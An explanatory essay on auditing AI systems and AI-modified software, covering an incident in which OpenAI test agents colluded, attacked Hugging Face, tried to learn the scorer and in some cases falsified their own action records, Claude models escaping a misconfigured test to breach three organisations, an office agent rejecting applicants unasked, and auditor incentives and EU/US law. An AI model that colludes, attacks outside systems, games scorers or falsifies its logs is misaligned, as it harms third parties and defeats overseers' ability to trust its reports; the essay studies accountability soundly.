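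The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had built the agents, chosen the test and run it on its own systems.

OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research employee working with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages, which numbered more than 70,000 including files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to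 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

The investigators could not assume the records were accurate. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, the agent had successfully falsified some of what the record showed, though only on a small scale. There was also far too much material for three people, so they used AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. This seems likely to become a general problem for auditors of AI-modified software, who will need AI to read the records and will have to check its work.

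The review improved as the investigators got more access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data and what was missing. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. If the work had ended after two days, METR might have published that mistake.

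By the 1998 standard, the review was only partly independent. The investigators had not built the agents, and METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the work. But OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and it excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It could also remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

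METR also admits that it worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think they are wrong. Few auditors would be so frank. Still, an auditor who needs the company's invitation for the next job can't report entirely without pressure.

The review did not cover the repairs, so it established a good deal about what the agents did in July but not whether OpenAI's later agents would do it again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned repairs dealt with the cause. METR says such an investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the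 company may well have trained another model. A short first report followed by a longer one would be a sensible compromise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company to work alongside its staff with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. NPR reported that on 29 September executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary document at the White House agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

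The first disagreement was about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI told Reuters it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

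Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access, as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out and criticises the terms of those agreements.

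| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty | Anthropic | How the company trains, builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays, and the rules on access and reporting were not settled in early October |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks and safety practices | A team of six |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
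| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for good results. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

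If Apollo's team works full time, it will spend more than twenty times as many person-days at OpenAI as METR's investigators did in their six days there in the summer. Its publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and can't establish independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

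Some of Apollo's findings will last longer than others. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that tough testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. A sound finding about past training or past use will remain true, but it will be little evidence about the next model. The claims about testing and detection are more relevant to what to expect from the models now in use, but OpenAI could undermine either by retraining a model or changing how it monitors its models.

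Even so, OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access than employees have. As thezvi points out, evaluators can't read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although a fast-changing company needs this kind of process audit most.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such dismissals could make staff cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

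Size is a problem at both companies. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because keeping up with the internal documents alone would take most of their time. They can't cover everything, but they could still find out a lot if they choose their own subjects and say clearly which areas they didn't reach.

### When the evaluator's test goes wrong

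Auditors can also cause harm. Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, was involved in hacking tests of Claude models that should have been isolated from the internet. Anthropic has disclosed that the models gained internet access during the tests and entered other organisations' systems, Tom's Guide reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) puts the number at three and describes the tests as misconfigured.

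Anthropic did much of the public explaining. It disclosed the breaches, which METR is now investigating. Irregular could have explained itself to Anthropic in private, which would have made Anthropic the forum in Bovens's sense. But Anthropic was poorly placed to judge Irregular, because its own models had done the damage and it had to explain its part in the tests. The organisations whose systems the models entered were in a worse position, since they had no say in who ran the tests or how.

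A regulator of auditors would have been a better forum. In January 2026, before the breaches came to light, Brundage and colleagues recommended creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would have the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. At the end of September, outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules, according to NPR.

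Whoever builds a test environment should have to show that it is sealed before any model runs in it. If Irregular built the environment, Irregular should answer for its configuration. Anthropic should still explain what evidence it asked for before running powerful models there, just as a device maker must answer to FDA for software it gets from another company. Hiring an outsider did not make such tests dangerous, because OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

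If the test environment fails to isolate the model, the test results are also in doubt. A model that can reach the internet may find help or answers that it wouldn't otherwise have had, so its score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. An evaluator that finds such a fault should warn the organisations that the model reached, and either withdraw the affected results or repeat the tests.

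## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that wants an audit usually picks the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. Suppose the alarm supplier hires a laboratory this way, and hospitals read the laboratory's report before they buy. The laboratory makes a profit of $20,000 on each yearly audit and expects ten more years of work if the supplier is happy. If it reports that the thirty-second rule misses dips on opioid wards, and the supplier goes elsewhere, it loses $200,000 in future profit. If it plays the problem down, it loses money only if somebody finds out. For honest reporting to be more profitable, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million if the chance of discovery were 2%, or $1 million if it were 20%.

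A laboratory can favour the company that pays it without being asked to falsify a result. It can test in the quieter wards, or mention the missed dips only in a paragraph about limitations on page 40. Reputation should discourage this, because reports from an auditor known to be lenient are worth less to the companies that buy them. But a hospital typically sees one report on one product, so it has little chance to learn which auditors are lenient.

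Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR took no payment for its review of the Hugging Face attack, so fees can't be the whole problem. An unpaid auditor may still depend on the company for access and tools. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators used an OpenAI model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

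### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on whether the auditor's incentives matter comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

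1. Each plant got an auditor by random assignment, so it couldn't pick a lenient one or drop a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the real figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put a number that had to pass without looking odd.

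Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This is a modest improvement. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would take a plant from being cleaner than half of the plants to being cleaner than about 58% of them.

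Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The experiment provides much less evidence about which of the four changes mattered most, because they were introduced together. A government that copied the random assignment but not the repeat measurements might get a much smaller effect.

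### What carries over to software

Software auditors face the same conflict of interest, since they also have clients to keep. Repeat checks may work better for software than for factory emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ, but a second laboratory that runs the same version of the alarm rule on the same recordings should get the same alerts. If the first laboratory had faked ten results and the second repeated a fifth of all the tests, chosen at random, the chance that it would recheck at least one fake is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Someone would have to keep the tested version, which is difficult when a model provider can retire it.

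But a repeat check catches only false numbers, and a software auditor can mislead with accurate ones by choosing what to test. In Gujarat, the regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure and set a limit for each, whereas nobody has set a limit for missed dips. A laboratory could test only orthopaedic wards and report its results accurately, and the second laboratory would confirm them all. For software, the second auditor should therefore choose some of its own cases as well as repeating the first auditor's.

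Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure dust, but an auditor assigned at random to an AI company might need months to understand its systems. The company might also object to showing trade secrets to an auditor it hadn't chosen. One compromise is to assign an auditor at random for several years at a time, so that it has time to learn the systems and the company can't dismiss it.

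The fall in pollution may be the result that applies least to software. Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close plants, so they had reason to fear a truthful report. If nobody acts on truthful reports about software, the reports may become more accurate without the software improving.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but leaves most of the decisions to the audited company. An employer may use an automated hiring tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.67 (20 ÷ 30). The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

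The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in hiring decisions, and each employer judges whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

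The city's enforcement didn't settle the matter either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. This approach was never likely to work, because job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

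Gujarat's reform depended on a list of who had to be audited, which New York lacked. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants were in the scheme and could send an auditor to any of them. New York's legal definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, but that rule does nothing about an employer that never hires an auditor.

### Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies training the most capable AI models. There are few such companies and they are easy to identify, so this mandate should avoid New York's worst problem. But it may make the choice of auditor matter more. A company that volunteers for an audit wants to convince somebody, so a lenient auditor is less useful to it, while a company that must be audited every year may just want to pass at the lowest cost.

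California has started by regulating auditors instead, with two laws enacted in September 2026. One creates a public registry of AI auditors and rules for their conduct (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The other lets the state give some of them a higher status as "independent verification organizations" if they show expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

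Nine days after the laws took their final form, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the dates forward:

| What has to happen | Date in the law | Date under the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state publishes its criteria for verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| The state opens the registry and a way to report misconduct by auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
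| Nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, then, auditors will be able to register but won't have to.

The independence rules cover most of the obvious conflicts. A registered auditor may not audit its own work, or accept an audit if a financial, business or other tie would likely impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who was responsible at the company for what is being audited during the previous 12 months. It must state in its report what it didn't examine and what access it lacked. A verification organization may accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

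That last rule would prevent the alarm supplier from paying the laboratory a bonus for a good report. The laboratory could still lose the $200,000 of future work, because the supplier can choose another laboratory next year without giving a reason.

Legislators also loosened a hiring rule in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars the individuals on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply to the company as soon as they finish.

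The laws are also narrower than they look, because a "covered" audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 instead covered audits of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, a laboratory that replays hospital recordings to see whether the alarm rule works may not be doing a covered audit, in which case it wouldn't need to register or follow the registry's rules.

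In the voluntary White House accord, signed eleven days after the governor's order, six AI companies said they will have an auditor, but no agency can penalise a company for dropping an auditor whose findings it dislikes. California, by contrast, can strike off an auditor for a lack of independence but can't make a company hire one.

### Proposals to take the choice away from companies

The governor's order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. The state published these recommendations in November with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal that engineers explain selected changes to an auditor without help from AI. The recommendations go much further than the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths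 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

Two of the recommendations would bring California closer to the arrangement in Gujarat. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors, could revoke a licence for a lack of independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings. This would help with the disputes over publication at OpenAI and Anthropic, because regulators could read findings that aren't public.

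The recommendations have no legal force, and they only suggest that legislators consider having the state assign auditors. They leave out the repeat measurements that may explain much of the result in Gujarat. They include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, it will add more to the bill for a thorough audit than for a quick one. The money might be better spent on a second auditor to repeat some of the first one's tests.

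### What an audit is worth in court

What a company gains from an audit affects what kind of auditor it wants. The first version of SB 813 that dealt with AI would have let a developer sued over an injury or property damage use a certificate as a complete defence. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. The final law contains neither provision. Where someone claims that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

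Suppose a patient sues the alarm supplier, and the supplier shows that a registered auditor examined its procedures in the spring. Under the complete defence, a valid certificate might have ended the case. Under the final wording, the court can consider the audit, but it can also ask whether the auditor looked at how the supplier approves its coding agent's changes and whether the supplier edited the alarm rule after the audit.

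According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, the meaning of the final wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An audit could also count against the company, because a covered audit report must describe the deficiencies found and, where appropriate, how to fix them. If a supplier ignored the report, the patient's lawyer could use that as evidence.

The weaker protection seems better, given how companies choose auditors. A certificate that defeated every claim would have been worth millions to a company facing a big lawsuit, and worth the same whether the auditor was strict or lenient. The final wording gives companies some reason to pay for an audit that will stand up to questioning. However, a cautious company gets less certainty for its money, and some companies may not bother with an audit.

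### Too few auditors, too many standards

One objection is that there aren't enough good auditors. BSA wrote to the California Assembly that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were expensive. A shortage makes random assignment difficult. If only three organisations can examine a frontier AI company, but one recently worked for that company and another has no staff free, only one is left to assign.

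The shortage of auditors gives them some independence, because a company with only three to choose from can't easily threaten to replace one. But an auditor that specialises in frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one is serious. METR's remark about soft pressure suggests that this dependence on a few clients has at least a noticeable effect.

California has responded partly by making it easier for accountants to do these audits. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards. This could increase the supply of auditors quickly. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, but few of them could tell whether a coding agent had broken an alarm rule. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary expertise between them, but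 for accountants that duty comes from their professional standards, so much will depend on how seriously their licensing board takes it. Demand for audits may also have to come before the supply of auditors, because few people will train for years to do audits that nobody has to buy. That is an argument for Illinois's approach, even if the early audits are poor.

The other objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason at a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, and warned that a registry without clear standards would produce inconsistent audits. The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

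The Chamber had a point. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and lets each auditor list the ones it uses. If one auditor's standard requires a test on high-risk wards and another's doesn't, the alarm supplier can choose the second auditor to get the easier standard. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, a state agency instead sets criteria for judging the assessors.

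Financial accounts are also a poor comparison in one respect, because accountants spent many decades agreeing on how to count money before the public could rely on audits. Waiting that long isn't sensible here. To limit the confusion, SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to align its criteria with existing audit standards where it can. A company can also reuse an earlier audit that meets the same requirements, which lowers the cost. Still, an auditor can do useful work before anyone agrees on a full standard, provided that someone other than the audited company writes a few tests that every auditor must run. For hospital alarms, replaying recordings from the wards at highest risk would be a good first test.

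### Does the auditor answer to the people harmed?

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. It secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in 2010 and PIP collapsed, which left the women with little hope of compensation from the manufacturer. Many sought compensation instead from TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company that had approved PIP's quality system. PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, as EU rules allowed.

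TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit. These were process audits, and advance notice made the usual weaknesses of such audits worse. A software supplier with a month's notice could likewise tidy up its records of who approved what.

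A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It also said that the rules existed to protect patients as well as to regulate manufacturers, and left it to national law to decide when a certifier owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts had disagreed for years, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to women in the case before it.

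So women harmed by the same fraud, under the same certifier, could win in one country and lose in another. The litigation had by then lasted about a decade, but it showed that a certifier can have to pay people who never hired it. EU rules already required certifiers to carry liability insurance. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory, which the court in Schmitt's case had treated as optional.

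California's new laws leave open whether an injured person can sue an AI auditor. Under AB 1405, an auditor that violates the law's rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the state's Attorney General. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law doesn't create a right to sue the auditor, protect it from lawsuits or require insurance. SB 813's clause on lawsuits concerns those who develop, modify or use an AI system, and auditors normally do none of these.

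An injured patient would therefore have to rely on California's ordinary law, where two older cases could lead to different results. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owed a duty of care in its audit only to its client, not to investors who lost money relying on its report. But in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. The patient on the opioid ward suffered a physical injury, as she did, but had probably never heard of the laboratory or seen its report. It is hard to predict which case a court would find closer.

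The patient might not find out what the laboratory had concluded until a lawsuit was under way. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company and to keep its evidence for ten years, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, though they will rarely know enough to do so. In Bovens's terms, the state agency, unlike the patient, is a forum for the auditor, because it can investigate and impose a consequence.

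It is more reasonable to hold an auditing laboratory liable for work that no competent auditor would have done, such as certifying alarm software without testing it on any high-risk ward, than for every failure. A laboratory that earned $20,000 from an audit and risked a $5 million judgment for any failure would charge far more, refuse the riskiest software or fill its report with disclaimers, and hospitals would learn less. The supplier made the change and should bear most of the cost. The laboratory should also be required to carry insurance so that the patient can collect. Its insurer would then have a reason to ask how it chooses its cases because, unlike the supplier, the insurer would lose money if the laboratory chose them carelessly.

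## Who is legally responsible after a system has changed?

Holding the supplier responsible is straightforward as long as only the supplier changes the software. But the hospital might retrain part of it on its own patients' data, or the model provider might replace the model it runs on. The legal question is then who counts as the maker of the changed system.

The EU's AI Act specifies who must check certain AI systems before people use them, and when someone must check them again. The EU's product liability directive specifies who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Neither law covers every AI-modified program, and each covers some that the other does not.

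### The first assessment and later changes

The AI Act regulates AI systems, and software written by AI isn't necessarily an AI system. The Act defines one partly by whether it infers from its input how to produce an output. The thirty-second alarm rule only compares numbers with thresholds, so it probably doesn't qualify, even though an AI agent wrote it. If the alarm software used a trained model to predict which patients were about to stop breathing, it would be an AI system.

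The Act's rule on changes applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. For these systems, the rule works as follows:

1. Before the system goes on sale or into use, its provider (the Act's term for the developer) carries out a conformity assessment. This has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, for a stated purpose. The result is the legal baseline.
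2. The provider can describe changes it expects to make later, much as a change control plan does. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider can set out in advance how it may change. Changes within those limits don't need a new assessment.
3. If someone makes a change that the assessment didn't foresee, the question is whether it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its purpose. If it does either, Article 3(23) calls it a substantial modification.
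4. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the only user will be the operator that already has the system.

CERRE cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doing the new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. That helps with an edited program, but after a change of model it is hard to tell which aspects are unaffected.

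The Act is inconsistent about how certain the effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a change if compliance "is affected". The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* covers a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. If a supplier replaces its model, the recital's wording would require a new assessment because accuracy might have fallen, while the article's wording would let the supplier carry on if its tests found no loss. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the supplier has the stronger argument, provided its tests were good enough to detect a loss.

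This scheme is hard to apply to self-modification. The Act exempts changes that the provider has "pre-determined". No provider could list in advance every rule that an agent will write for itself, but it could describe the admission gate that the rules must pass and the gate's margins. It isn't clear whether describing the gate pre-determines every rule it admits. If it does, the first assessment needs to examine the gate very carefully, because nobody will have to assess the admitted rules afterwards.

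### When the modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an operator or other outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it remains the provider of the unmodified copies that other customers use.

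The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* still requires the original supplier to give the new provider adequate technical documentation, a list of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This requirement doesn't apply if the supplier had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Suppose the hospital retrains the breathing model on its own patients' records. If the supplier anticipated local retraining in its first assessment and set limits for it, the supplier remains the provider. If it didn't, and the retraining affects the model's compliance, the hospital becomes the provider and must carry out a new assessment. The hospital's technicians would do the same work in both cases, so who is responsible depends on what the supplier wrote before the sale.

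This could discourage hospitals from fixing faults. In Europe, a hospital that retrained a model on local data, as Epic now recommends for its sepsis model, could take on the supplier's duties, while a hospital that left a known fault alone would not. A supplier that wants its customers to tune the product can prevent this by covering local retraining in its first assessment, but one that would rather shed responsibility has a reason to leave it out.

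CERRE also finds that the modifier has no direct duty to tell the original provider what it has done. The supplier and the hospital might therefore both go on believing that the supplier is the provider, and neither would carry out the new assessment.

### Who carries out the assessment?

For most purposes on the high-risk list, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* doesn't involve an outside body at all in these cases. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need one unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, which often brings in a certifier like TÜV Rheinland. (The 2026 amendments also changed Article 43, and the service desk's page still carries the earlier wording,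 so some of this may have altered.)

The provider of a recruitment tool thus writes the baseline, decides whether a later change is substantial and, if it is, judges the result. National authorities can disagree, but only if they learn of the change. The Commission can require outside assessment for more of the listed purposes, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough certifiers. The shortage of capable auditors could delay such a requirement.

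### Four changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants, which the vendor has assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider.

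CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves all of them unsettled.

| Change | Reason to require a new assessment | Reason not to | Who would be the provider if it is substantial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same data and functions | The retailer |
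| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Results may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and retraining is routine | The retailer |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people get through | The vendor supplied the controls for doing this | The retailer |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Accuracy changes significantly | The first assessment may have foreseen it | The vendor, as before |

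Wider use is the change most likely to count as substantial. If a tool was assessed for hiring shop assistants, its accuracy with accountants is unknown. But the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the conditions of use. If the vendor had written "job applicants" instead of "entry-level retail roles", the retailer's use of the tool for accountants might not have counted as a change in law, even though the tool would have been no better at judging them.

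**Routine retraining** is harder to classify because its effect is unknown until someone measures it. Suppose the old version shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women, and the retrained version shortlists 30% of men and 23% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's has fallen from 0.93 to 0.77, although the retailer used the same kind of data and edited no code. CERRE suggests that guidance could include numerical thresholds where feasible, so that the retailer would at least know what to measure.

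The vendor seems able to solve the problem with the scoring weights. It built the controls, so it expected customers to use them, but it may not have tested every setting. It could assess a range of settings and lock the rest. A retailer's adjustment within that range would then be a foreseen change.

When the vendor replaces the model, it remains the provider, and the only question is whether it must assess the tool again. If the vendor wrote only "we will update the model from time to time" in its earlier assessment, it predicted that a new model would arrive but not how that model would behave, so excusing it from a new assessment would make little sense. The vendor would have a much stronger case for being excused if it had included a plan naming the tests each new model must pass, including tests for different groups of applicants.

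Small changes can also add up. If each monthly retraining lowered the tool's accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point, every update might look like maintenance, but the loss would reach six points in a year. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, which would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies that gave its project support or input. Periodic reviews would suit them less, which makes the suggestion somewhat more credible.

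### An agent that takes itself into a high-risk use

Article 25 assumes that a person or company changes a system's purpose, but an agent may change it without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose office agent to reduce the number of unanswered emails. The agent finds that most of them are job applications, ranks the applicants and rejects the weakest 150. It has done what a high-risk recruitment tool does, but the company never chose to use it for recruitment.

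CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases. A general-purpose system also has no initial assessment that defines its purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring the change. The problem also arises gradually when HR staff who have the agent for general office work start using it to compare candidates.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may narrow this gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an unofficial summary by datalawgy, says that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting high-risk uses, the draft treats the provider as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service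 won't help if the advertising suggests them. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that for employment decisions, the draft considers how much the system actually influences the outcome, so having a manager formally approve each rejection may not be enough to avoid the rules.

If the final guidelines keep this approach, the company that sold the office agent would often be the provider of a high-risk system. That leaves the case where the seller consistently excluded recruitment and the employer never asked for it. Holding the employer responsible would be reasonable in that case, because the employer gave the agent access to the inbox and could have stopped the agent from sending rejections.

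### A company that adds tools without training the model

A company can build software around an existing model so that the model can search files, run programs and keep working on a task for hours. This software, often called a harness, can make the model much more capable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act has no clear role for the company that builds the harness.

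Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission considers whoever modifies a general-purpose model to have made a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A hospital that fine-tuned the model with 10²⁰ calculations would be at one ten-thousandth of the threshold, and adding a harness uses no training computation. This test is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to make a change rather than the change's effect.

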